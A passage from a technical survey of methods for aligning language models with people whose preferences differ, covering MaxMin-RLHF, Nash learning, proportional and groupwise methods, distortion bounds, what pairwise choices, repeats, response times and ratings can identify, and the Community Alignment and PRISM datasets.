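*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains the language model to maximize the lowest average reward among groups of annotators, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Annotators don't need group labels, but the developer must know which choices came from the same annotator. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its annotators' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the language model for that group.

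In a small test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so neither group had to give up much.

A larger test used GPT-4 to simulate users with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The language model trained with max-min beat its starting model in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60.0% for the other. Training with a single reward model gave 55.1% and 45.1% on the ten-to-one data, and 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size. The second comparison is fairer because the max-min training data also had equal groups. The test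 used only 50 instructions, so small differences are uncertain.

Max-min protects small groups as much as large ones, which is both its attraction and its main weakness. If type B were one person in a thousand, the second reply would have an average utility of 0.997, but max-min would still choose the first reply, with its utility of 0.5. A tiny group with extreme preferences could therefore decide what everyone receives.

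Another weakness of max-min, noted earlier, is that adding a constant to one group's utilities can change the result. Adding 3 to both of type B's utilities would make the lowest utility 0.5 for the first reply and 1 for the second, so max-min would switch to the second.

### Finding a model that no other model beats

Nash learning, from Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoids scores. Its preference model reads both responses together and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Write P(π beats π′) for the chance that a person prefers a response from language model π to one from π′. The aim is to find the π that maximizes

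the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′).

This is a game between two players, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. No other model can beat the resulting model more than half the time. In practice, the language model writes one response, a blend of its current and starting versions writes another, and the reward is the predicted chance that the first response wins.

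*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that Nash learning approximates a voting method that always selects the option that beats every other by a majority, if one exists. In the paper's example, three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red wins seven pairwise votes, blue six and green two, so a single reward favors red. Nash learning selects blue, which a majority prefers to either alternative. Blue wins with or without green, so Nash learning avoids the reversals that adding a third reply can cause under Borda count. It also resists distortion from near-duplicate responses.

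When majority preferences form a cycle, Nash learning mixes the options. If red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one, Nash learning gives each color a third of the time. Munos and colleagues argue that this reflects diverse preferences better than training on a single reward, which would lead a model to give one color every time after a tiny change in the votes. However, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that Nash learning is just as abrupt with two replies. If 50.1% of people prefer one reply, it gives that reply every time, apart from the effect of the penalty. In the Chatbot Arena votes discussed earlier, cyclic preferences were only slightly more common than chance would produce, so the mixing may seldom matter.

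The rule also ignores how much people have at stake. In the original 90/10 case, the offensive reply wins 56% of comparisons, so Nash learning selects it, as a single reward does.

### Giving each view its share

Kim and colleagues aim for a model that gives each response at least roughly as often as people rank it first. Pairwise comparisons cannot determine these shares exactly. Suppose half the population ranks the grief replies secular, neutral, religious, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every comparison is then a tie, and nobody ranks the neutral reply first. Every comparison is also a tie if all six possible rankings are equally common, but in that case a third of people rank the neutral reply first.

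The data do set an upper limit. People who rank a response first choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the response's lowest win rate against any rival. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and give response i with probability

π(i) = u(i) / (sum of u over all responses).

In the 70/30 grief example, u is 0.7 for the secular reply and 0.3 for each of the neutral and religious replies. Dividing by their sum, 1.3, gives probabilities of about 54%, 23% and 23%. The secular and religious replies therefore each get about 77% of their fair shares, which are 70% and 30%. The remaining 23% of the probability goes to the neutral reply, which nobody ranks first.

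This method limits manipulation. Believers could lower the other replies' win rates by misreporting their preferences, but they could not raise the religious reply above 30%, their share of the population. Under Borda count, a few dishonest votes can change which reply wins outright.

Proportionality reduces a recommendation's general appeal. Using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, Kim and colleagues measured how often people ranked each method's recommendation above a random movie. The rate was 78% for a single reward, 77% for Nash learning and 60% for the proportional method. However, the proportional method recommended every movie at least 49% as often as its share of first choices, while the other two never recommended some people's favorites. An adjustable setting moves the method gradually toward the majority's choice. The difference in appeal was smaller in a test with a language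 model and two groups that preferred different styles, where the proportional method beat the starting model in 84.0% of comparisons and direct preference optimization did so in 84.8%.

The guarantee weakens as the number of possible responses grows. With M responses, no method that uses only pairwise choices can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its fair share in all cases. This limit is two thirds for three responses and 2% for a hundred. The method also assumes that people always choose what they prefer. With Bradley-Terry noise in the modified 90/10 case, the second reply wins 57% of comparisons, so the method gives it 57% of the time even though 90% of people prefer it. More than half the time, Type B people then receive a reply they strongly dislike, and the average utility falls to 0.61.

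### How much average utility a rule can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares training methods by their distortion. This is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method may achieve only half of what was possible. In the paper's model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses A over B with probability σ(s · [u(A) − u(B)]). The larger s is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer.

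They prove that if each person makes only one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

even with unlimited people. This is 1.08 when s is 1, 2.5 when s is 5, and 5 when s is 10. More reliable choices make the worst case worse because they reveal less about the strength of a preference. Someone who nearly always picks the better reply gives the same answers whether it is slightly or vastly better.

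The table gives the bounds when s is large. In the last column, the model has to stay close to its starting version.

| | Free to give any response | Must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | at least about s, at most of order s² | grows exponentially with s, or has no limit |
| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| Best possible with one choice per person | about s/2 | about s/2 |

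A single reward's distortion can be unlimited if the two candidate responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Direct preference optimization has the same bounds as a single reward.

The proof for Nash learning is short. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

2σ(s(u − v)) − 1 ≤ t·u − c·v,

where t = s/2 and c = (1 − e^(−s)) / (1 + e^(−s)). The left side is a person's chance of choosing the first response minus the chance of choosing the second. Let the first come from the Nash model and the second from the model with the highest average utility. No rival beats the Nash model more than half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. Therefore t times the Nash model's average utility is at least c times the best average utility, and the ratio of the best to the Nash model's is at most t/c, which equals D(s).

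This is a strong argument for Nash learning over a single reward if the goal is average utility and the developer fears the worst case. But the guarantee is modest. With s at 10, it ensures only a fifth of the best average. A ratio also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. In the original 90/10 case, if utilities are rescaled so that −10 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1, the averages of 0.5 and −0.1 become about 0.95 and 0.90. Choosing the offensive reply then gives a ratio of only 1.06, although type B gets the lowest possible utility.

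### Guarantees for every group

A good average can hide a bad result for a particular group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the bound D(s) to every group on a list chosen in advance. It compares each group's average utility with what the group would get from its best fixed mix of responses.

A user may be young, a parent and a coffee expert, so a developer can't simply run Nash learning separately in each group. Running it for each combination of groups is also impractical, because K groups can overlap in up to 2^K combinations, many with few members. The new method, GLHF, keeps one mix of responses and one weight for each group, and serves each user a weighted blend of the mixes for that user's groups. After the user chooses between two responses, GLHF shifts the mix for each of those groups toward the winner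 and gives more weight to groups whose mixes did better than the blend. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of the population.

The guarantee improves when a group's members agree. With enough data, the group's loss of average utility is at most

[D(s) − 1] × (average utility of each member's favorite response − average utility of the group's best mix).

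If all members share a favorite and the model is allowed to give it every time, the difference is zero and the group loses nothing. If the difference is 0.05 and s is 5, the loss is at most about 0.08.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated choice per person for training. They measured distortion for six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups based on age, gender and expertise. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning, which was worse than the 1.12 from serving the coffees at random. In a second test, a language model playing people with different backgrounds rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were factually wrong. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with GLHF, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with random answers.

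The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a separate sample of the ratings, which probably made the groups more informative than a developer's first guess would be. GLHF also requires data on each user's groups during both training and use, so it could not give believers and nonbelievers different replies without a record of their faith.

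## What pairwise choices can and cannot reveal about differing people

A rule for combining preferences can use only the information in the data, so a better model cannot remove the bound D(s) that Gölz and colleagues proved for one choice per person. Asking people different questions can remove it. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Average utility is identifiable from only some kinds of feedback.

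### What choices do well

Pairwise choices are quick to make and don't require annotators to agree on what "7 out of 10" means. Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, cite research on job performance, attitudes and judgments of other people in which comparisons were more valid and less prone to noise than absolute ratings.

Pairwise choices are sufficient when everyone has the same utilities. In that case, a reply that wins 56% of comparisons has a utility about 0.24 higher for everyone. Even when people disagree, win rates are all a developer needs for goals defined by win rates, such as a Borda count or Nash learning. Win rates are not enough when the goal depends on how strongly people feel or on which people disagree.

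### Two populations with the same win rate

In the 90/10 case, 90% of people (type A) prefer the second reply by 0.5, and the other 10% (type B), who find it offensive, prefer the first by 10.5. The second reply wins 56% of comparisons, the same as in a uniform population where everybody prefers it by 0.24.

If each person chooses once, 56% favor the second reply in both populations. The answers therefore can't show which population they came from, and adding a million people only makes the 56% more precise. Yet the second reply's utility minus the first's averages +0.24 in the uniform population and 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.6 in the other, so a developer who wants the highest average utility should choose the second reply for the uniform population and the first for the other.

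Asking each person twice distinguishes the two populations. In the uniform population, the chance that someone picks the second reply both times is 0.56 × 0.56, or 31%. In the 90/10 case, it is 0.9 × 0.622², or 35%, because people of type B almost never pick that reply.

| | Uniform population | 90/10 case |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in utility (second reply minus first) | +0.24 | −0.6 |
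| Second reply wins a single comparison | 56% | 56% |
| Same person picks the second reply twice | 31% | 35% |
| Same person picks the first reply twice | 19% | 23% |
| Same person picks each reply once | 49% | 42% |

If about 550 people each chose twice, a developer could tell which of these two populations the data came from, with a 5% risk of error either way.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) turns this comparison into a general test. The test subtracts the rate at which people contradict their own earlier answers from the rate at which two people disagree. The remainder comes from lasting differences between people. In the uniform population both rates are 49%, so the remainder is zero. In the 90/10 case two people disagree 49% of the time, but one person contradicts an earlier answer only 42% of the time, which leaves 7 percentage points.

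Forced choices also hide people who have no preference. An even split could mean that everyone's leaning changes from day to day, that two firm camps oppose each other, or that nobody cares and people pick at random. Asking the same people again can reveal the camps, but detecting indifference requires an option to abstain or declare a tie. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions that called for averaging out noise, personalizing, or asking for more information. A rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than guessing. Adding only repeats or only abstentions still left two of the three cases indistinguishable, while using both reliably identified all three. The simulations follow the paper's own model of choice, so they confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about real annotators.

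### Why more people don't help

The 90/10 case involves one pair of replies, but Gölz and colleagues prove their bound with a population in which comparing many different replies doesn't help either. Suppose s, the reliability of people's choices, is 5. About 4.8% of people value one special reply at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special reply at 0 and all others at 0.02. The small group nearly always picks the special reply, and the large group picks the other reply only slightly more than half the time, so every pair of replies splits 50 to 50.

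The special reply has an average utility of 0.048, about two and a half times the 0.019 for each other reply. But the data would look identical if any other reply were the special one, so no method can do better than picking at random. With a hundred replies, a random pick would find the best one 1% of the time.

The proof relies on the model of choice described earlier, with the same s for everyone, and on people's preferences being unrestricted. Adding a restriction can change the conclusion. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a different way to combine choices from people who disagree, which gives weak preferences less influence than standard training does and strong ones more. The method assumes that users' preferences spread equally far on both sides of the average, in which case the reply that wins most comparisons also has the higher average utility.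 In the 90/10 case the spread is very lopsided, and the majority picks the wrong reply.

Collecting several choices per person doesn't help if the training method ignores which choices came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their bound still applies to any method that rarely selects a reply beaten by every other reply. That includes both standard single-reward training and Nash learning. To do better, a method has to use the links between a person's answers, so the dataset has to record those links.

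### How many times to ask

Two choices per person distinguish the uniform population from the 90/10 case, but they don't determine average utility in general. In a third population, half the people might prefer the second reply by 1.08 and the other half prefer the first by 0.52. If everyone chooses twice, 35% pick the second reply both times, 23% pick the first both times, and 42% pick each once. The 90/10 case gives the same results, but its average difference is −0.6, compared with +0.28 in this population. A third choice would separate the two, because 23.4% of this population would pick the second reply three times in a row, compared with 21.7% in the 90/10 case. Another pair of populations would match on three choices and differ on the fourth.

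Let Δ be the smallest gap in average utility that the developer needs to detect. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats per person must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), and that this many is enough. The obvious method, which estimates each person's utility difference and averages the estimates, needs far more repeats, in proportion to 1/Δ². Each estimate has to stay within the possible range, so a person at the top of the range can only be underestimated, and averaging over more people doesn't cancel such errors.

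A better method uses a series. If a person picks the second reply with probability p, the difference in utility is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Here p³ is the chance that the person picks the second reply three times in a row, so three repeats are enough to estimate the first three terms without knowing p. Each further repeat adds a term, and the terms left out shrink quickly.

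How quickly they shrink depends on how decisive people are. Someone of type B would pick the offensive reply about once in 36,000 comparisons, so a short run of refusals looks the same whether the person objects by 5 or by 10.5. In the 90/10 case, the series first gives an average with the correct sign, negative, at 51 choices per person. Other methods might need fewer, but Aiyer and Shao's lower bound also shrinks more slowly when people are decisive. The smallest gap that d repeats can detect is at least proportional to tanh(s/4)^d / d. The factor tanh(s/4) is 0.24 when s is 1, so each repeat helps a great deal, but it is 0.99 when s is 10.

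Most people don't have to choose many times. One version of the method randomly draws the number of times each person chooses, and gives more weight to the few long sets of answers. In simulations with five options, people made an average of between 1 and 2.24 choices per pair, although some had to make many.

These results assume that the developer knows s, that s is the same for everyone, and that one person's answers to the same question are independent, like tosses of the same loaded coin. The last assumption is doubtful because a person who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it, and Gölz and colleagues allow for repeated answers that match perfectly. If everyone in the uniform population stuck to their first answer, 56% would pick the second reply every time and 44% would pick the first, which is the same data that two firmly opposed camps would produce.

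Researchers can hide people's earlier answers and wait before asking again, as in the small three-day study described above. However, a long wait gives people time to change their minds, which makes lasting differences look like noise. The rate at which people repeat their answers doesn't show which of these happened, because correlated and independent answers can produce the same rate.

Public comparison sites collect almost none of these data. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 votes each. Users write their own prompts, so even those two or three votes will rarely be about the same pair of responses.

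### Choosing among three

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that when a developer can ask each person only one question, a choice among three responses can reveal hidden types of people that a choice between two cannot.

Return to the nonbelievers and believers who value the secular, neutral and religious replies at 2, 1 and 0 or the reverse, and suppose each group makes up half the population. Every pairwise comparison splits 50 to 50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Now ask each person to pick a favorite from all three. In the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of picking a reply is proportional to e raised to its utility, so the neutral reply is the choice of

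e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 24%

of people in both groups, and the other two get 38% each. Indifferent people would pick each reply a third of the time. The neutral reply's shortfall shows that the population contains opposing tastes.

One set of three responses gives only two independent percentages, which can't describe a whole population, so the general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, requires many sets. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, that the features vary freely in every direction, and that the responses people see don't depend on their tastes. It also rules out populations with too many extremely strong preferences. Under these conditions, if an unlimited number of people each make one three-way choice, their choices reveal the full distribution of weights.

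The weighted sum makes the strong assumption that a tenth of the difference in features makes a tenth of the difference in utility. If that were true in the 90/10 case, a developer could show people a second reply that differed a tenth as much from the first. Type A would prefer it by 0.05 and type B would reject it by 1.05, so it would win 48.7% of comparisons, and even one pairwise choice per person would be enough to identify the better reply. But a person who objects to hearing that a death was part of God's plan may object just as much to a brief mention of it.

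Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated people, each with one of three personality types, two of which were exact opposites. Each person chose once among three phrases, such as "act wild and crazy". The method, EM-DPO, estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type, trains a language model for each type by weighting each person's choice by those probabilities, and repeats both steps.

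| Percentage of test choices predicted correctly | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

The third option improved results for the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but they still fell short of those of a developer who knew everyone's type. The theorem's identifiability guarantee assumes unlimited data, and a real dataset can be far too small for it to hold.

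Many varied pairwise choices from the same person would also reveal that person's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of choices needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model may have thousands of features. The user vectors and prototypes described earlier need fewer choices because they assume that people differ in only a few ways.

### What response times add

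A website can also record how long each choice takes, at almost no cost. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that these response times can make average utility identifiable even when every choice comes from a different, anonymous person.

They use the drift-diffusion model, described earlier, in which stronger preferences produce faster decisions. Evidence accumulates with random noise and a steady drift v toward the preferred option, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold, b or −b. The chance of picking the preferred option is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

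If b is set to reproduce the percentages in the 90/10 case, type B people decide about five times as fast as type A people, so people who pick the first reply are faster on average than those who pick the second. In the uniform population, both groups take equally long. Response times therefore distinguish the two populations even when each person makes only one choice.

To estimate the average, Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that is large for fast decisions and small for slow ones. They derive the only smooth weight that is correct on average for every strength of preference. In the 90/10 case it averages 2.04 for type A and 10.5 for type B, so the estimate is

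0.9 × (0.622 − 0.378) × 2.04 − 0.1 × 10.5 ≈ −0.6,

which is the true average. The same calculation for the uniform population gives +0.24.

The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, although it can estimate that threshold from the data. A cautious person has a higher threshold and takes longer to choose, so the method would underestimate the strength of their preferences. It also has to separate decision time from reading time, which is long for chatbot replies.

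The evidence from real people involves simpler decisions. Echenique and colleagues analyzed 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They estimated the average of the participants' individual preferences with and without response times, then measured how closely each estimate matched the direction of that average, where 1 is a perfect match. At 5,000 choices, the match was about 0.998 with response times and 0.994 without them, so ignoring response times caused little distortion in this population. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, so nobody can run the same test on them.

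### Ratings, stated strength and reasons

We can learn how strongly people feel more directly by asking them. Pearce and Erosheva observe that ratings can show whether someone's first and second choices are nearly equal or far apart, which a ranking can't. Ratings can also show that both replies are bad.

But people use rating scales differently and often give several items the same score. Adding more points to the scale may add noise instead of precision. A scale also limits how strong an objection people can express. Suppose everyone in the 90/10 case rates the first reply 7 out of 10, and type A rates the second reply 8. If one point is worth 0.5 in utility, type B's objection equals a drop of 21 points, but type B can only lower its rating from 7 to 1. The second reply's average rating is then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3, which is higher than the first reply's 7 even though the first reply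 is better.

Rankings and ratings can each supply information that the other lacks. Pearce and Erosheva's model gives each item a quality between 0 and 1 that determines both its ratings and its chance of beating other items. The ratings determine the level of quality, which comparisons alone can't, and the rankings separate items that share a rating. The model also sorts people into groups with different tastes and estimates how many groups there are. One of its tests used a survey in which Japanese adults ranked ten kinds of sushi and rated them on a five-point scale. The model doesn't require a person's rankings and ratings to be consistent, but it assumes that people in the same group use the scale in the same way.

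Annotators can also say how much better the chosen response is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work on the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset that used these ratings in Bradley-Terry training, either to adjust the score gap required by the loss or to give strong preferences more weight. In the 90/10 case, if only type B calls its preference strong, the first reply gets the higher score once each strong choice counts more than 2.2 times as much as any other. The result then depends on the weight the developer chooses and on whether annotators mean the same thing by "much better".

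Written reasons can explain why annotators disagree, while numbers show only how much they disagree. An annotator might write "I assumed they lost their job" or "this assumes the user believes in God", which helps distinguish a misunderstanding from a difference in values. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that asking for separate ratings of qualities such as safety and accuracy costs more than asking for a choice, and that developers must decide on the qualities before collecting the data. Free text doesn't require developers to choose the qualities in advance, but it takes time to write, and a person or model has to interpret it. People may also give reasons that had little to do with their choice. Reasons rarely show how much the choice matters to the annotator, because a mild objection and a deep one can use the same words.

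### Can strength be compared between people?

Averaging utility across people also requires a unit of utility to mean the same thing for everyone, and repeated choices don't guarantee this. Even a thousand choices from each person would show only how consistently that person chooses, which depends partly on temperament.

Suppose type B people choose ten times as consistently as type A people who feel equally strongly. Their 10.5 would then be worth only 1.05 on type A's scale, and the average difference would be 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.05 = +0.35, making the second reply better. Any factor above 2.3 reverses the answer, and pairwise choices contain no information about the factor.

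Economists have long known that something like this assumption is necessary. Arrow's impossibility theorem states that no voting procedure based only on rankings can meet a few basic conditions. As Echenique and colleagues explain, d'Aspremont and Gevers showed in 1977 that the theorem depends on treating people's utilities as incomparable, and that allowing some comparison makes a rule such as average utility possible.

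Response times can help separate strength of preference (drift) from caution (threshold). A person with a drift of 1 and a threshold of 1 makes the same choices as someone with a drift of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, but the second person decides four times as fast. Using response times to compare strength of preference between people requires assuming that the random part of the evidence is equally large for both. If it is smaller for one person, that person will appear to have stronger preferences even when they don't.

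Another option is to put everyone on the same scale by definition. Work on voting often assumes that each person's utilities add up to the same total or span the same range. With only two replies, an equal range makes every preference count the same, so the majority wins and type B's objection loses its extra weight. This protects the result from people who exaggerate, but it ignores real differences in what is at stake.

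The choice between these conventions is partly moral, and more data cannot settle it. Evidence from outside the comparisons can still make some answers more plausible. For example, a low-income student who never hears about a grant loses a measurable amount of money, and a developer can see without a theory of utility that this matters more than a slightly longer reply.

### What each kind of feedback identifies

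| Feedback | What it can identify | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two responses per person | The share of people who pick each response; utility differences if everyone agrees | A few seconds to a few minutes of reading | For average utility, that people agree or that their differences are symmetric |
| The same choice several times per person | Lasting disagreement; average utility to a precision that improves with each repeat | Repeated work and a record of who chose | Repeated answers are independent; everyone is equally consistent for the same strength of feeling |
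| Many different pairs per person | That person's weights on each feature | A number of choices that grows with the number of features | Utility is a weighted sum of known features |
| A favorite among three or more responses | The distribution of tastes in the population | More reading and a harder decision | Utility is a weighted sum of features that vary widely and independently of taste |
| An option to abstain or declare a tie | The share of people with no preference | Fewer usable choices | People use the option when they have no preference, not to save effort |
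| Response time | Average utility, even from one anonymous choice each | Almost nothing to record | Everyone has the same threshold, and reading time can be separated out |
| Ratings | Strength of preference, and whether responses are good or bad overall | More thought per response, and many ties | People use the scale in the same way, and its ends are far enough apart |
| Stated strength ("much better") | Rough differences in strength | One extra click | People mean the same thing by the same words |
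| Written reasons | Misreadings, errors and conflicting standards | Time to write and interpret | The stated reason is the one that mattered |

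## Collecting choices in which differences can show

For every kind of feedback in this table, people can only judge the responses they see. If every candidate reply to the grieving user is secular, the data contain no information about who would have wanted a religious one.

Suppose the model with personal weights on shared features has two features, brevity and religious content, and a believer has weights of (0.5, 2) while a nonbeliever has (0.5, −2). If they compare two secular replies that differ in brevity by 2 points, both people score the shorter one 1 point higher and choose it 73% of the time. Neither reply has religious content, so the religious weights are multiplied by zero, and a million such comparisons would fit a weight of 2, 0 or −2 equally well. Adding one point of religious content to one of two equally brief replies distinguishes the two people, because the believer chooses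 that reply 88% of the time and the nonbeliever 12%.

A reward model trained only on secular replies will still score a religious reply, but the score is a guess based on what the network learned elsewhere. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) calls the features that vary between candidate replies a dataset's measurable preferences, and those that predict people's choices its expressed preferences. A feature has to vary between candidates before people's choices can show a preference about it.

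### What people chose and what models wrote

The Community Alignment study, which supplied the example of the grieving user, tested how much this matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that matched each country's adults on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a funny wedding toast.

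For each prompt, people chose among four responses. One was the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. For the other three, the researchers asked Llama to write responses expressing different values, then selected two that took opposite sides and one that was balanced.

About 70% of the prompts tested two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which give more weight to reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

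These dimensions omit much, including humor, tone and most of the differences in length and format that annotators elsewhere disagree about. Zhang and colleagues chose them after a pilot in which about 200 people per country could also write the response they wanted, but they acknowledge that the pilot may have missed other values. Some people may also have chosen a response for reasons unrelated to the value it was meant to express.

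Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, a balanced response 0.5, and a traditional or survival response 0. In all five countries, people's average scores centered near the balanced point but spread into every combination of values. The five distributions looked much alike, so most of the variation on these prompts was within countries, which matters for any method that relies on country labels.

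Twenty-one language models then answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer fell to one side of the balanced response. The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. In English, almost all of the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

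People chose Llama's ordinary answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, so the 41% figure does not mean that they disliked the models' answers. The main analysis excludes these choices because the ordinary answer usually leaned the same way as one of the other three, which would have given that side two of the four options. When the researchers included them, people's scores shifted toward self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

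Excluding so many choices also makes each person's score unreliable. Someone who saw 20 prompts would have seen about seven per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. An American who picked the ordinary answer 61% of the time would then have fewer than three scored choices per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other responses three times would have a 74% chance of scoring either at most one third or at least two thirds. Some of the spread between people is therefore due to chance, but chance does not explain why the models leaned to one side when the population as a whole did not.

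### Generating candidates that differ

Developers usually create candidates by drawing several responses independently from one or more models. In the study, only 15% of sets of four responses generated this way contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival response. If every response is equally likely to be traditional, this implies a chance of about 4% per response. Making the models' word choices more random did not reliably help.

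In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of response in a set of candidates makes another of the same kind less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Traditional responses then appeared in 60% of sets and survival responses in 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. Independent sampling would need at least 23 responses per prompt to reach 60%.

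When GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, it began every answer with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one suggested spending just five minutes on the task, and another observed that life isn't all about productivity. Only a choice from the second set can show whether a user would rather be pushed or reassured.

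The researchers next tested whether training could make use of the added variety. They took prompts from PRISM and gave each one three different sets of candidates. GPT-4o chose the response in each set that best expressed a given value, standing in for an annotator who always wants that value. Four methods then tried to teach this preference to a language model:

- prompt steering, which puts ten chosen responses in the model's instructions
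- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate chosen responses
- direct preference optimization (DPO), applied after supervised fine-tuning
- group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, also applied after supervised fine-tuning

The table shows how often the judge found the trained model's responses closer to the target value than the original model's. A result of 50% means training had no effect. The model is Llama 3.1 8B.

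| Target value and method | One model, independent candidates | 21 models, independent candidates | One model, negatively correlated candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: prompt steering | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Traditional: supervised fine-tuning | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| Traditional: DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional: GRPO | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |
| Survival: prompt steering | 40.1% | 49.4% | 42.8% |
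| Survival: supervised fine-tuning | 46.9% | 61.4% | 73.9% |
| Survival: DPO | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Survival: GRPO | 49.2% | 65.0% | 79.6% |

The three methods that change the model's parameters worked much better with contrasting candidates written by one model than with candidates written independently by 21 models. Prompt steering gained little, and when the target was survival values, it did worse with contrasting candidates than with those from the 21 models. Contrasting candidates also made the models' usual values easier to learn. With DPO, the result for self-expression rose from 68% with one model's independent candidates to 96% with its contrasting ones.

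The same judge labeled the training data and scored the results, so its errors are unlikely to explain the large gaps between the columns. But a judge that applies one value to every prompt is far more consistent than a person. Zhang and colleagues consider their evidence for the new method weaker than their evidence against the old one, because they tested the new method only on these two dimensions.

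### PRISM

The prompts in that test came from the first large attempt to record who prefers what. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through the crowdworking site Prolific. Participants first described their backgrounds, their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave. Most then held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on a controversial topic.

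Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, each linked to a participant's profile. The ratings partly show how strongly participants preferred one answer to another, although people use rating scales differently.

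People from different backgrounds often raised the same subjects. For example, seven religious and seven nonreligious participants asked almost identical versions of "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the prompts matched this closely, so disagreement did not come only from groups asking different questions.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. In the US sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others.

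The researchers also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white, the US sample as a whole did at least as well as when a representative group chose, but nonwhite participants did worse.

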